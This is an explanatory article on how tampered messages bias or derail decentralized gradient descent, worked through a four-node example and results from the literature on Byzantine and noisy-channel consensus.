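# Why plain decentralized gradient descent fails when messages are tampered with

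## What are decentralized gradient descent and message tampering?

Decentralized gradient descent (DGD) is a method for training one shared model on a network of computers without a central server. Each computer, or node, keeps its own data and its own copy of the model. In every round it sends its copy to its neighbours, averages the copies it receives with its own, and adjusts the result slightly to fit its own data better. The raw data stay where they are, and no single machine's failure would stop the training. Yuan, Ling and Yin (2013) list wireless sensor networks, teams of vehicles or robots, and smart grids among the applications in *On the Convergence of Decentralized Gradient Descent*.

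Message tampering, also known as a man-in-the-middle attack, means altering one of those copies on its way from an honest sender to an honest receiver. Plain DGD does not check the messages it receives, and *RESIST* (Fang, Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a tamper-resistant variant, calls it particularly vulnerable for that reason. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) traces the failure to the averaging step. That step also makes the method work when nobody interferes.

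### The update

Suppose there are $n$ nodes, and let $f_i(x)$ be the local loss of node $i$: a number that measures how badly the model $x$ fits that node's data. The model is a vector of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. The nodes want the model with the lowest average loss,

$$\min_x \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x).$$

A central server could solve this by ordinary gradient descent. It would collect the gradient of every $f_i$ (the direction in which that loss rises fastest), average them, and take a small step the other way. Without a server, each node instead runs

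$$x_i(k+1) = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\,x_j(k) - \alpha \nabla f_i(x_i(k)).$$

Here $x_i(k)$ is node $i$'s copy of the model after $k$ rounds, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that node $i$ gives to node $j$'s copy. The weight is zero unless $j$ is a neighbour of $i$ or is $i$ itself. The weights form the $n \times n$ mixing matrix $W$. The term $\nabla f_i(x_i(k))$ is the gradient of node $i$'s own loss at its current copy, and the step size $\alpha$ is a positive number that scales the node's gradient step. Since the gradient depends only on the node's current copy, the node can compute it while waiting for messages.

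This form of the method goes back to *Distributed subgradient methods for multi-agent optimization* (Nedić and Ozdaglar, 2009), which allows losses with kinks and a network whose links change over time. Its analysis already contained a trade-off that recurs in later work, between the accuracy of the final answer and the number of rounds needed to reach it. Yuan and colleagues trace the wider field of decentralized optimization to work in the 1980s.

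### Four nodes, one number

A small example that can be checked by hand has four nodes with a link in each direction between every pair, so twelve one-way links in all. The nodes can be thought of as sensors with readings $a = 0, 2, 4, 6$. The model is a single number $x$, and node $i$ has the local loss $f_i(x) = \tfrac12 (x - a_i)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean of the readings, so the optimum is 3.

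All weights are $1/4$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The gradient of $f_i$ is $x - a_i$, and the update becomes

$$x_i(k+1) = \bar{x}(k) - 0.1\,(x_i(k) - a_i),$$

where $\bar{x}(k)$ is the network average, the mean of the four current models. If every node starts at 0, training runs as follows.

| Node | Local optimum $a_i$ | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
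| 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1.68 | 2.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 1.86 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 2.04 | 3.09 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Mean | 3 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 1.95 | 3.00 |

The distance between the network average and 3 shrinks by a tenth each round, so the average converges to the optimum. Each individual node instead stops $(a_i - 3)/11$ away from 3, on the side of its own reading. Yuan and colleagues explain why this has to happen with a constant step. If every node were at the optimum, the next round would move them off it, because the local gradients there sum to zero but are not all zero themselves. Node 4, for example, would take a step of 0.3 from 3 towards its reading of 6.

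The average is exactly 3 only because all four losses have the same curvature. If their curvatures differed, the average would generally be slightly off too.

### Why averaging works when messages are honest

The weights in each row of $W$ are non-negative and sum to 1, so each node takes a true weighted average of what it receives. A matrix with this property is row-stochastic. In the standard analysis the columns sum to 1 too, which makes $W$ doubly stochastic: each node's copy carries a total weight of 1 across all the nodes that use it. Add up the $n$ updates and the mixing then cancels out, leaving

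$$\bar{x}(k+1) = \bar{x}(k) - \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f_i(x_i(k)).$$

This is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, except that each node computes its gradient at its own model $x_i(k)$ instead of at the network average. Yuan and colleagues therefore treat it as gradient descent with an inexact gradient. The inexactness is harmless as long as the nodes' models stay close to one another.

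Mixing keeps them close. Let $\beta$ be the second-largest eigenvalue of $W$ in absolute value. Each round of mixing multiplies the existing disagreement by at most $\beta$, while the gradient steps add at most $\alpha D$ of new disagreement, where $D$ is an upper bound on the size of the nodes' gradients taken together. Summing the leftovers from all past rounds gives $\alpha D(1 + \beta + \beta^2 + \dots)$, and so no node that starts from zero is ever further than

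$$\frac{\alpha D}{1-\beta}$$

from the network average. In the four-node example one round of mixing wipes out all disagreement, so $\beta = 0$. The bound comes to about 0.75, against an actual final gap of at most 0.27. Sparse networks do much worse. On a ring of 100 nodes, each giving weight $1/3$ to itself and to its two neighbours, $\beta$ is about 0.9987 and the factor $1/(1-\beta)$ is about 760.

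*Distributed Subgradient Methods and Quantization Effects* (Nedić, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2008) proves a version of this for networks whose links change over time. It is enough that the links active within some fixed number of rounds together connect all the nodes. The paper also indicates why the column sums matter, since under doubly stochastic weights every node's loss counts equally in the long run.

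Without that condition, honest nodes with fixed row-stochastic weights and suitable shrinking steps minimise an unequally weighted sum of the losses, as Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016) show in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*. If all four nodes in the example gave weight $1/2$ to node 4 and $1/6$ to each of the others, training would converge to 4 instead of 3, even with no attacker. If the weights keep switching between two such matrices, the nodes may oscillate between two answers and never converge. This matters for screening, which discards or limits suspicious neighbour values before averaging, because it usually breaks the column-sum condition.

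### How close honest training gets

Yuan and colleagues proved that, with a constant step size, the error falls geometrically until the models are within a distance of order $\alpha/(1-\beta)$ of the optimum. They assumed that the average loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is always at least some positive constant $\mu$ ($\mu = 1$ in the example). For losses that are merely convex, the gap in loss shrinks more slowly, like $1/k$, until it too is of order $\alpha/(1-\beta)$.

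A smaller step gives a smaller neighbourhood and slower training. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the four nodes would end between 2.97 and 3.03, but the network average would need 459 rounds to cover 99% of its initial distance to the optimum, compared with 44 rounds for $\alpha = 0.1$.

The step size can also be too large, in which case DGD fails even if no messages are tampered with. Yuan and colleagues give a three-node example in which every node has the same optimum, 1. Above a critical step size, the models grow without bound, and at exactly that size, two of the nodes swap the values 0 and 2 forever. They also tested their theoretical limit on the step size, 0.1038, in a simulation of 100 nodes with 30% of all possible connections. Training converged at that limit and clearly diverged at 0.12. A diverging run is therefore not by itself evidence of an attack, and any test of tampering has to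 use a step size at which DGD converges without tampering.

Shrinking the steps over time removes the leftover error. Sundaram and Gharesifard state the usual conditions on the step $\alpha_k$ in round $k$: the steps must sum to infinity, and their squares must have a finite sum. The first condition is needed in the example because the error of the network average is multiplied by $1 - \alpha_k$ each round, and if the steps shrink too fast, the product of these factors does not approach zero. The second condition keeps the accumulated effect of disagreement finite.

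That theorem assumes bounded gradients, but the gradients of the example's quadratic losses grow without bound. *On the convergence of decentralized gradient descent with diminishing stepsize, revisited* (2022) shows that if the total loss is strongly convex, suitably chosen shrinking steps reach the optimum without this assumption. The guarantee is weaker for non-convex losses, which are usual with neural networks. *On Nonconvex Decentralized Gradient Descent* (2016) shows, again assuming bounded gradients, that any point the models keep returning close to is a stationary point, where the average loss has zero gradient but may not be at its minimum.

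Reaching the exact optimum is slow here too. With steps $\alpha_k = 1/(k+10)$ and a start at 0, the four-node network average is $27/(K+9)$ away from the optimum of 3 after $K$ rounds. The worst node takes about 100 rounds to get closer to the optimum than it would under the constant step of 0.1. After 1,000 rounds, every node is within about 0.03 of the optimum.

### Tampering with messages

All of these results assume that node $i$ receives what node $j$ sent. Fang and colleagues drop the assumption. In their model an attacker sits on some of the links, and over an attacked link node $i$ receives

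$$x_j(k) + \zeta_{ij}(k)$$

in place of $x_j(k)$. The added term $\zeta_{ij}(k)$ may be anything at all, large or small, and may or may not depend on the true message. The attacker cannot reach node $i$'s own copy, which crosses no link, or its gradient step, which uses only local data. Every node follows the algorithm faithfully.

The attacked links may change every round. The only numerical limit on the attacker is the attack budget $b$, the largest number of falsified messages that any node receives in one round. With $b = 1$ in the four-node example, each node may get one false value among its three incoming ones, so an attacker could falsify four of the twelve messages each round and hit every link within three rounds. A defender who stopped using each link after its first attack would then have none left, although two thirds of the messages in every round were genuine. More generally,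 Fang and colleagues point out that treating every link ever attacked as permanently lost can be far too pessimistic. They do not claim that a moving attack does more harm than the worst fixed one.

The idea of honest nodes with faulty links predates its use in machine learning. Tseng and Vaidya (2014) studied it in *Iterative Approximate Consensus in the presence of Byzantine Link Failures* for the simpler task of agreeing on a number, and they credit the model to Santoro and Widmayer. The attacker in Tseng and Vaidya's model knows the algorithm, the network, the state of every node and the content of every message. It can alter or drop messages, and it can corrupt the link from $i$ to $j$ without corrupting the reverse link. Tseng and Vaidya limit the number of bad links across the whole network. Fang and colleagues instead allow up to $b$ false messages per receiver, so the total they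 allow grows with the number of nodes. Other work on consensus, surveyed in *Recent Results on Fault-Tolerant Consensus in Message-Passing Networks* (2016), keeps the faulty links fixed for the whole run.

### How tampering differs from a Byzantine node

Most research on attacks against decentralized training concerns nodes that misbehave. A Byzantine node may send anything, including different values to different neighbours in the same round. Sundaram and Gharesifard use "malicious" only for a weaker kind of node, which must send all its neighbours the same value, as in a radio broadcast.

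A Byzantine node looks to its receivers like an honest node whose outgoing links are all attacked in every round. Fang and colleagues therefore treat Byzantine nodes in their model as a fixed pattern of attacked links. If the network has at most $b$ Byzantine nodes, each receiver gets at most $b$ false messages per round, so guarantees for tampering still hold for the honest nodes.

The target depends on whether a node is Byzantine or is honest but has its messages tampered with. Nobody can make a Byzantine node report its data truthfully, so the usual goal is the best model for the honest nodes alone. Fang and colleagues therefore replace the losses of the Byzantine nodes with constants. If node 4 in the example is Byzantine, its reading of 6 is excluded and the target becomes 2, the mean of 0, 2 and 4. If node 4 is honest and someone tampers with its messages, its reading still counts and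 the target remains 3. Node 4 must then also end up with a good model itself, a requirement that doesn't apply to Byzantine nodes.

The network may be unable to reach that target, because with $b = 1$ the model allows an attacker to control all three of node 4's outgoing links in every round. Such an attacker could send the other nodes exactly what a Byzantine node 4 would have sent, and they could not recover the 6 from the messages they received.

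## How does a falsified message become a lasting error?

A false value enters node $i$'s model through the weighted average, so its effect depends on the weight of the link that carried it. If an attacker adds $\zeta_{ij}(k)$ to the message from node $j$, node $i$ finishes the round $w_{ij}\zeta_{ij}(k)$ away from where the true message would have put it. The injected error of node $i$ is the sum of these amounts over its incoming links,

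$$e_i(k) = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\,\zeta_{ij}(k).$$

The rest of the update stays as it was. Write $x(k)$ for the list of all the nodes' models, $\nabla f(x(k))$ for the list of their local gradients and $e(k)$ for the list of injected errors. A round of DGD under attack is then

$$x(k+1) = W x(k) - \alpha \nabla f(x(k)) + e(k).$$

Larsson and Michelusi (2025), in *Unified Analysis of Decentralized Gradient Descent*, study the same recursion, where $e(k)$ is noise, interference or rounding in the channel. Much of what engineers know about unreliable channels therefore also applies to tampering. The main difference is that an attacker's additions need not average out to zero, as channel noise usually does.

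### What averaging removes and what it keeps

It helps to leave out the gradients at first. With $\alpha = 0$ the recursion unrolls to

$$x(k) = W^k x(0) + \sum_{s=0}^{k-1} W^{k-1-s}\, e(s).$$

Every past error is still in the sum, mixed once for each round since it arrived. The effect of mixing depends on how the error is spread over the nodes. Each round of mixing multiplies differences between nodes by at most $\beta$, just as it does for honest disagreement. If the combined size of the injected errors never exceeds $E$ in any round, and the nodes start in agreement, no node is ever further than $E/(1-\beta)$ from the network average.

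The average itself is another matter. A doubly stochastic $W$ preserves it, whether the values that went into it were true or false, and so

$$\bar{x}(k) = \bar{x}(0) + \sum_{s=0}^{k-1} \bar{e}(s), \qquad \bar{e}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i(s).$$

Averaging only reduces differences between nodes, so it can't correct an error that all the nodes share equally. The column-sum condition makes every node's loss count equally in honest training, but when messages are tampered with, it also keeps every injected error in the average at full size.

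Errors can also accumulate without growing indefinitely. *The asymptotical error of broadcast gossip averaging algorithms* (Fagnani and Frasca, 2018) analyses a scheme in which one random node at a time broadcasts its value, and each receiver moves a fraction $q$ of the way towards it. All messages are true, but the average still shifts a little each time because the sender does not move. Each shift is proportional to the remaining disagreement, which shrinks geometrically, so the total shift stays finite. On expander graphs (sparse networks that are nonetheless well connected), the expected squared error falls in proportion to $1/n$. On a large complete network with $q = 1/2$, it is about a third of the variance of the starting values. An attacker's additions don't depend on the disagreement, so they can stay just as large after the nodes agree.

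### How strongly the gradient pulls back

With the gradients back in, the network average follows

$$\bar{x}(k+1) = \bar{x}(k) - \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f_i(x_i(k)) + \bar{e}(k).$$

In the four-node example the mean gradient is $\bar{x}(k) - 3$, so the deviation $d(k) = \bar{x}(k) - 3$ obeys $d(k+1) = (1-\alpha)\,d(k) + \bar{e}(k)$. If all the losses had curvature $\mu$ instead of 1, the factor would be $1 - \alpha\mu$. The gradient is the only part of the update that uses the data, so it is the only part that depends on whether the average is correct.

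Larsson and Michelusi prove a general version. They assume that $W$ is symmetric, that every local loss has curvature at least $\mu$, and that the gradients change at a limited rate. For a small enough step, one honest round multiplies the distance between any two sets of models by at most $1 - \alpha\mu$. The proof uses a matrix $A$ that turns the difference between two sets of models into the difference between their gradients. An honest round multiplies the difference between the models by $W - \alpha A$. The largest eigenvalue of $W$ is 1 and corresponds to shifts common to all nodes. Subtracting $\alpha A$ lowers the largest eigenvalue to at most $1 - \alpha\mu$.

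Now take the same training run with and without tampering, and let $\delta(k)$ be the difference between the two after $k$ rounds. The contraction gives

$$\|\delta(k+1)\| \le (1-\alpha\mu)\,\|\delta(k)\| + \|e(k)\|.$$

As long as the injected errors stay below $E$, the difference can never exceed $E/(\alpha\mu)$, however cleverly the attacker times them.

With a constant step size, DGD leaves a gap to the optimum even without an attack. Measuring the error from the honest run instead of the optimum keeps that gap from being attributed to the attacker. *Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints* (2026) notes the same steady-state bias in DGD's close variants.

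### A single false message fades

Suppose the four nodes have settled at their final values without tampering, and an attacker then adds 4 to one message from node 4 to node 1. The link has weight $1/4$, so node 1's value is 1 too high at the end of the round, and the network average is 0.25 too high. The error in the average then shrinks by a tenth each round, so half of it is gone within seven rounds and 99% within 44.

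The error from a much larger falsification does not last much longer. The deviation falls tenfold about every 22 rounds, so adding 4 million instead of 4 would prolong the error by only about 130 rounds. The error from a burst of false messages fades in the same way once the burst stops. After 50 rounds of tampering and 50 honest rounds, the average in the example would be about 0.01 off.

This follows from the contraction, which has a single fixed point that training approaches from any start. Once the attacker has left, the tampered models are just an unusual starting point. The argument depends on strong convexity. With a non-convex loss, large enough tampering could move the models near a different minimum, and later rounds without tampering might never bring them back.

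### A constant offset builds up

Now let the attacker add 4 to the message from node 4 to node 1 in every round. Each round puts another 0.25 into the network average, while the gradient removes a tenth of what is already there:

$$d(k) = 0.25\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{k-1}) = 2.5\,(1 - 0.9^k).$$

The table gives the deviations from the honest final values.

| Rounds of tampering | Node 1 | Nodes 2, 3 and 4 | Network average |
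|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 1.40 | 1.63 |
| 50 | 3.17 | 2.26 | 2.49 |
| Limit | 3.18 | 2.27 | 2.50 |

The average ends at 5.5 instead of 3, ten times as far off as a single round of tampering would put it. In general, when the losses all have curvature $\mu$, the limit is

$$d = \frac{\bar{e}}{\alpha\mu},$$

the average injected error divided by the share of the deviation that the gradient removes each round. At that point the two balance, and the models stop moving.

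For a loss of any shape, if training settles under a constant injected error, the mean of the local gradients there equals $\bar{e}/\alpha$ instead of zero. In the example, this is $0.25/0.1 = 2.5$. How far the models move before the mean gradient reaches that value depends on the curvature along the way. In a direction where the loss is ten times flatter, the same offset moves the models ten times as far.

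There may also be no point where the gradient steps balance the attack. If the four nodes had the losses $|x - a_i|$, whose slope is never more than 1, the gradient steps could lower the average by at most 0.1 a round. The attack raises it by 0.25, so the average would climb by at least 0.15 every round while the tampering lasted.

Errors in the gradients do much less damage than errors in the messages. Larsson and Michelusi point out that the step size scales down gradient noise but not communication noise. If node 1 misjudged its gradient by 1 in the same direction every round, the average would end up 0.25 off at any workable step size. The offset in the message is added in full, while the correction is multiplied by $\alpha$, so smaller steps make the error from the message larger.

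With quadratic losses the system is linear, so an offset of 40 would move the average by 25, far outside the range of the sensors' readings. Anand and Bastianello (2025), in *Security of Distributed Gradient Descent Against Byzantine Agents*, use a linear model to study how much harm a Byzantine node can do by adding a bias to its state. In their setup, one other node watches for attacks by checking how much its own model changes between rounds. They prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large if the size of the bias is not limited. This kind of check is weak, probably because a large error can persist while the model barely changes. In the example, by round 50 the constant offset moves the average by little more than 0.001 a round, although the average is almost 2.5 away from where it should be.

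### The error spreads to nodes the attacker never touched

Nodes 2, 3 and 4 receive only genuine messages in this attack, yet each ends 2.27 above its honest value. The error reaches them in the second round, when node 1 sends out its actual model, which is already wrong. If these three nodes checked every message against what their neighbours had sent, they would find no discrepancy. Node 1's final error is only 0.91 larger than theirs.

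If all links have equal weight, moving the attack from one link to another does not change its effect on the average. In each round, the attack adds the sum of $w_{ij}\zeta_{ij}$ over all attacked links, divided by $n$, to the average, so the choice of link matters only through its weight. If the attacker hit each of the four receivers in turn, one per round, the average would still end at 5.5. Each node would be about 3.3 above its honest value just after being hit, and 2.2 or 2.3 above it in the other rounds. With unequal weights, an attacker who can choose the link shifts the average most by attacking the one with the largest weight.

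The example uses only a quarter of the tampering that an attack budget of $b = 1$ allows. Adding 4 to one of the messages sent to each node would add 1 to the average each round and move it by 10, to 13, even though the highest reading in the network is 6.

In a large, sparse network, the average can hide most of the harm. In the earlier ring of 100 nodes with weights of $1/3$, if the losses have curvature 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, a constant offset of 4 on one link moves the network average by only 0.13. But the node at the end of that link ends 3.5 away from its honest value, and its two neighbours end 2.1 away. Five links away the shift is about 0.24, and ten links away it is below 0.02. The gradients shrink the error before mixing can carry it far, so most of it stays near the attacked link.

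### Random noise

Channel noise also corrupts messages, though not maliciously, and researchers studied it well before they studied tampering in decentralized training. Most of the early results concern pure averaging, where nodes try to agree on the mean of their starting values without using gradients.

Xiao, Boyd and Kim (2007), in *Distributed average consensus with least-mean-square deviation*, add independent noise with mean zero and variance 1 to every node's value in every round. The total squared deviation from the average settles at a finite level, the sum of $1/(1-\lambda^2)$ over all the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $W$ except the one equal to 1. The nodes therefore stay close together, but their average performs a random walk, and its variance grows in proportion to time whatever weights they use. (The paper prints the variance as $t$ after $t$ rounds, but with $n$ independent noise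 terms of variance 1 it should be $t/n$.) For four nodes that average fully, the total squared deviation is 3 at all times, or 0.75 per node, while the variance of the average reaches 25 after 100 rounds.

*Distributed Consensus Algorithms in Sensor Networks With Imperfect Communication* (Kar and Moura, 2007) describes this as a dilemma between bias and variance, because running longer brings the nodes closer to the right average in expectation but also adds more noise. Its first solution is to shrink the weight on received messages over time, under the same two conditions that apply to shrinking gradient steps. With probability 1, the nodes then agree on a random number whose expected value is the right average and whose variance depends on the sum of the squared weights. In one simulated network with 100 nodes, 500 links that each fail 40% of the time, and noise of variance 30, the paper's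 formula gives a mean squared error of about 0.12. Smaller weights reduce this error but slow the agreement.

The second method restarts a short run many times from the same starting values and averages the results. Averaging reduces the noise, which differs from run to run, but it would leave a constant offset unchanged because the offset would be the same in every run.

Rajagopal and Wainwright (2008), in *Network-based consensus averaging with general noisy channels*, also damp the updates over time, but they claim convergence to the exact starting average for any noise of finite variance. This conflicts with Kar and Moura's result when the noise is independent on each link, and Kar and Moura look right. The noise in the first round shifts the average, and nothing makes the noise in later rounds cancel that shift. The exact average would survive if the noise terms summed to zero over the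 nodes, which happens, for example, if each node compares its neighbours' values with the same noisy copy of its own value that it sends to them.

Adding gradients turns the random walk into a fluctuation of limited size. If $\bar{e}(k)$ has mean zero and variance $s^2$, independently in each round, the variance of the network average levels off at

$$\frac{s^2}{1-(1-\alpha\mu)^2} \approx \frac{s^2}{2\alpha\mu}.$$

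This grows as $\alpha$ shrinks, but its square root, the typical deviation, grows more slowly than the shift from a constant offset. Larsson and Michelusi obtain a bound with the same dependence on $\alpha$ and $\mu$ for the models of all nodes together. In the four-node example, suppose the attacker adds random values with mean zero and standard deviation 4 to the messages from node 4 to node 1. The average is then typically 0.57 away from the optimum, compared with 2.5 when the attacker adds a constant 4. Without gradients, it would typically be off by 2.5 after 100 rounds and by 7.9 after 1,000.

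Unintended noise can also produce a lasting bias. The evidence comes from diffusion, a close relative of DGD in which nodes average after taking their gradient steps. *Diffusion Adaptation over Networks* (2012) shows that the expected models still converge to the optimum when zero-mean noise affects the exchanged models. If the nodes also exchange the input data of a regression and noise affects the data, the error no longer has mean zero. *Diffusion Adaptation over Networks under Imperfect Information Exchange and Non-stationary Data* (2011) finds that the mean error then settles at a steady value, much as it does under a constant offset.

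For noisy channels, *Decentralized Gradient Descent* (2026) gives received messages less weight once communication noise becomes the main source of error, so that less noise accumulates.

### Falsehoods that grow with the model

So far the additions have had a fixed typical size. An attacker who can read the messages can also make the addition depend on the model, for instance by multiplying the model by a constant. Suppose the attacker doubles every message from node 4 to node 1. Node 1's model rises and pulls up the others, including node 4's, so node 4's next message is larger. The network average settles at about 7.7, above every reading in the network.

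If the attacker triples the messages, training no longer converges. The models grow by about 1.2% a round and double roughly every 56 rounds. If the attacker multiplies the messages by ten, the models grow by about 30% a round. In this example, training stops converging at a factor of 2.76, where the feedback through the false message exactly offsets the pull of the gradients.

Larsson and Michelusi find a similar threshold for random noise whose standard deviation is $\omega$ times the size of the model. Their convergence proof requires $(1-\alpha\mu)^2 + \omega^2 < 1$. They also give an example in which the two terms sum to exactly 1 and the mean squared error grows forever. When $\alpha\mu = 0.1$, the condition holds for $\omega$ below about 0.44.

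An attacker may instead replace the message with a fixed value, so the error added to the message shrinks as the models approach that value. This lets the attacker steer the models toward a chosen point, while a constant offset only controls how far their average moves from the honest average.

### Does accumulated false data prevent convergence?

Fang and colleagues say that DGD accumulates falsified data through its averaging step, and that this "ultimately prevents convergence" to the solution. The recursion supports this claim for an attacker who keeps pushing in the same direction, but the claim is too strong for falsified data in general.

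With a constant step size and strongly convex losses, the effect of any finite burst of tampering eventually dies out, as does the effect of tampering that continues forever but shrinks towards zero. Additions that cancel out do far less damage. If the attacker alternates between adding 4 and subtracting 4 on the link from node 4 to node 1, the average eventually swings 0.13 to either side of 3. This is a nineteenth of the shift caused by a constant 4, even though each message is just as wrong. If the attacker instead adds 4 on a link into node 1 and subtracts 4 on a link into node 2, the average does not move, but node 1 ends 0.91 too high and node 2 ends 0.91 too low. If the losses had unequal curvatures, the average would generally shift too.

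A net bias in the injected errors over the long run keeps the average away from the optimum, and the attacker can create this bias with few messages. Adding 40 to one message every ten rounds injects as much in total as adding 4 in every round, and it falsifies only one of the 120 messages the nodes exchange in those ten rounds. The average would jump to 3.8 above the optimum after each false message and fall to 1.5 above it before the next one. Its mean over time would be 2.5 above the optimum.

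## Can one attacker decide where training ends?

An attacker who wants to steer the models towards a chosen point can replace a message with a constant $c$. If the message comes from node 4, the addition in the error recursion is then $c - x_4(k)$. The receiver in effect has a neighbour whose model stays fixed at $c$ throughout training.

### A message that always reads 100

Suppose the attacker replaces every message from node 4 to node 1 with 100. The network average then follows

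$$\bar{x}(k+1) = \bar{x}(k) - \alpha\,(\bar{x}(k) - 3) + \frac{100 - x_4(k)}{16}.$$

The gradients pull the average towards 3, the false message pulls it towards 100, and training settles where the two pulls cancel. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each pull is then 3.86 per round.

| Step size $\alpha$ | Node 1 | Nodes 2, 3 and 4 | Network average | Weight of $c$ in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.8 | 38.0 to 38.3 | 41.6 | 40% |
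| 0.01 | 89.8 | 86.5 | 87.3 | 87% |
| 0.001 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.5% |

The last column comes from solving for the final values with a general $c$. For $\alpha = 0.1$ the average ends at

$$0.399\,c + 0.159\,(a_1 + a_2 + a_3) + 0.123\,a_4,$$

so the attacker's number counts about two and a half times as much as any honest reading. Node 4's reading counts least because one of its three outgoing messages never arrives.

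Even with a constant step size, an attacker who knows the weights, the step size and the readings can move the average to any value. To bring it to 100 with $\alpha = 0.1$, the attacker would keep sending 247. Repeatedly sending 6, a plausible value because it is node 4's own reading, moves the average from 3 to 4.09.

Small steps also let the false value spread long before the data have much effect. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the average covers 99% of the way from 3 to the value where it settles in about 66 rounds. Without the attacker, training with the same step size needs about 4,600 rounds to cover 99% of the initial distance to the optimum.

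### One fixed value draws in every node

In the table, the average gets closer to 100 as the step shrinks. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove the limiting case in their Proposition 4.3. A single adversarial node holds its value at some constant, and all the others run the usual averaging and gradient updates. Every other node then converges to that constant under four assumptions:

- there is a path of links from the adversary to every other node;
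- the weights that nodes give to themselves and their neighbours stay above some positive number;
- the gradients (or subgradients, where a loss has kinks) never exceed some bound $L$;
- the step sizes shrink to zero.

The proof puts the adversary last in the list of nodes and writes its behaviour as an ordinary row of the mixing matrix, one that gives weight 1 to itself:

$$A(k) = \begin{bmatrix} A_{RR}(k) & A_{RA}(k) \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

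The block $A_{RR}$ holds the weights that regular nodes give to one another, and $A_{RA}$ holds those they give to the adversary. The full matrix $A(k)$ has a left eigenvector $q' = (0, \dots, 0, 1)$, so $q'A(k) = q'$ in every round. Its entries measure how much each node's value counts in the agreement that repeated mixing produces. For a doubly stochastic matrix, every entry is $1/n$, but here the adversary has all the weight.

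By a lemma in the paper, every model approaches the weighted mean $q'x(k)$ if the steps shrink to zero. That mean is now just the adversary's value.

The gradients cannot offset the attack because each one can move a node by at most $\alpha_k L$, which goes to zero, while mixing keeps pulling the nodes towards the adversary at a rate that does not shrink. For example, if the four nodes had the losses $|x - a_i|$ and a constant step $\alpha$, the same attack on one link would leave their average $15\alpha$ below $c$. With a step of 0.1, the gap would be 1.5 whether $c$ was 100 or a million.

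The quadratic losses in the example violate the third assumption, but the conclusion still holds for them. With steps $\alpha_k = 1/(k+10)$, the attacked average is at about 98.6 after 1,000 rounds, whereas the same steps brought every honest node to within about 0.03 of the optimum in honest training. The attack only requires the steps to shrink to zero, while honest training also requires their sum to be infinite.

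### From an adversarial node to a tampered link

Proposition 4.3 concerns a node, but a fictitious fifth node is enough to cover the tampered link. This node always holds $c$, and its only outgoing link leads to node 1, where it takes over the weight that node 4's message used to have:

$$A = \frac14\begin{bmatrix} 1&1&1&0&1\\ 1&1&1&1&0\\ 1&1&1&1&0\\ 1&1&1&1&0\\ 0&0&0&0&4 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The rows sum to 1, and the fifth node reaches node 1 directly and the others through node 1. The proposition therefore applies if the gradients are bounded and the steps shrink, so all four honest nodes end at $c$. This includes node 4, even though every message it sent and received was true.

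The attacker can move to another link in each round. This changes the upper rows of $A$ but not the last one, so the left eigenvector is still $(0,0,0,0,1)$. The attacker can also skip rounds. *Detection of Insider Attacks in Distributed Projected Subgradient Algorithms* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a version for models with many parameters in which an attacker only has to reach some honest node at least once in every window of a fixed number of rounds. The links among the honest nodes, taken together over some fixed number of rounds, must also connect them. The attackers disguise their target value with noise that fades exponentially, so their messages resemble those of a node that is gradually converging. The honest nodes still converge to the target. The paper's training algorithm moves every model back into a permitted set after each step, so the target has to lie inside that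 set.

Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that a subtle attacker can steer the outcome undetected, though they concede that a neighbour who repeats one number forever should be easy to notice.

### Stubborn people

Sundaram and Gharesifard compare their result to the effect of "stubborn" agents in opinion models. In the DeGroot model, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their acquaintances' opinions. A stubborn agent gives weight 1 to their own opinion, so it never changes. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) explains that a group reaches consensus if it has a single stubborn agent who influences everyone, but cannot if two stubborn agents disagree. In *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019) prove the single-agent result under weaker assumptions than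 earlier work. They also show that everyone converges to the stubborn agent's opinion in a model where people's opinions are random yes-or-no variables.

Training with a constant step has a counterpart in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012), which also allows for partly stubborn agents, who listen to others but keep some attachment to their initial opinion. Everyone's final opinion is then a weighted average of the initial opinions of the fully and partly stubborn agents. An honest node with a quadratic loss behaves in just this way, because when training settles its model satisfies

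$$x_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}x_j + \alpha a_i}{1+\alpha}.$$

The step size determines how strongly a node's own data influences its updates. As the step size shrinks to zero, that influence disappears, and the attacker becomes the only participant that doesn't simply move toward its neighbors' values.

An attacker can also keep the nodes apart by using different constants for different nodes. Suppose each node receives one false message per round, which an attack budget of $b = 1$ allows. Nodes 1 and 2 receive 100 in place of a message from node 3 or 4, and nodes 3 and 4 receive −100 in place of a message from node 1 or 2. As the steps shrink, the first pair settles at 33.3 and the second at −33.3. The network average is then 0, which is closer to the optimum than in any row of the table, but no node has a usable model.

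### What a single message can do

These results concern the long run. Within one round, an attacker can set the receiver's weighted average to any value, because changing one input shifts the average in proportion. Ye and Ling (2024), in *Generalization Error Matters in Decentralized Learning Under Byzantine Attacks*, observe that the average "can be arbitrary even when there is only one Byzantine agent". For example, when the nodes are at their honest final values, an attacker can make node 1's average exactly 100 by sending 391.3, which brings the sum of the four inputs to 400.

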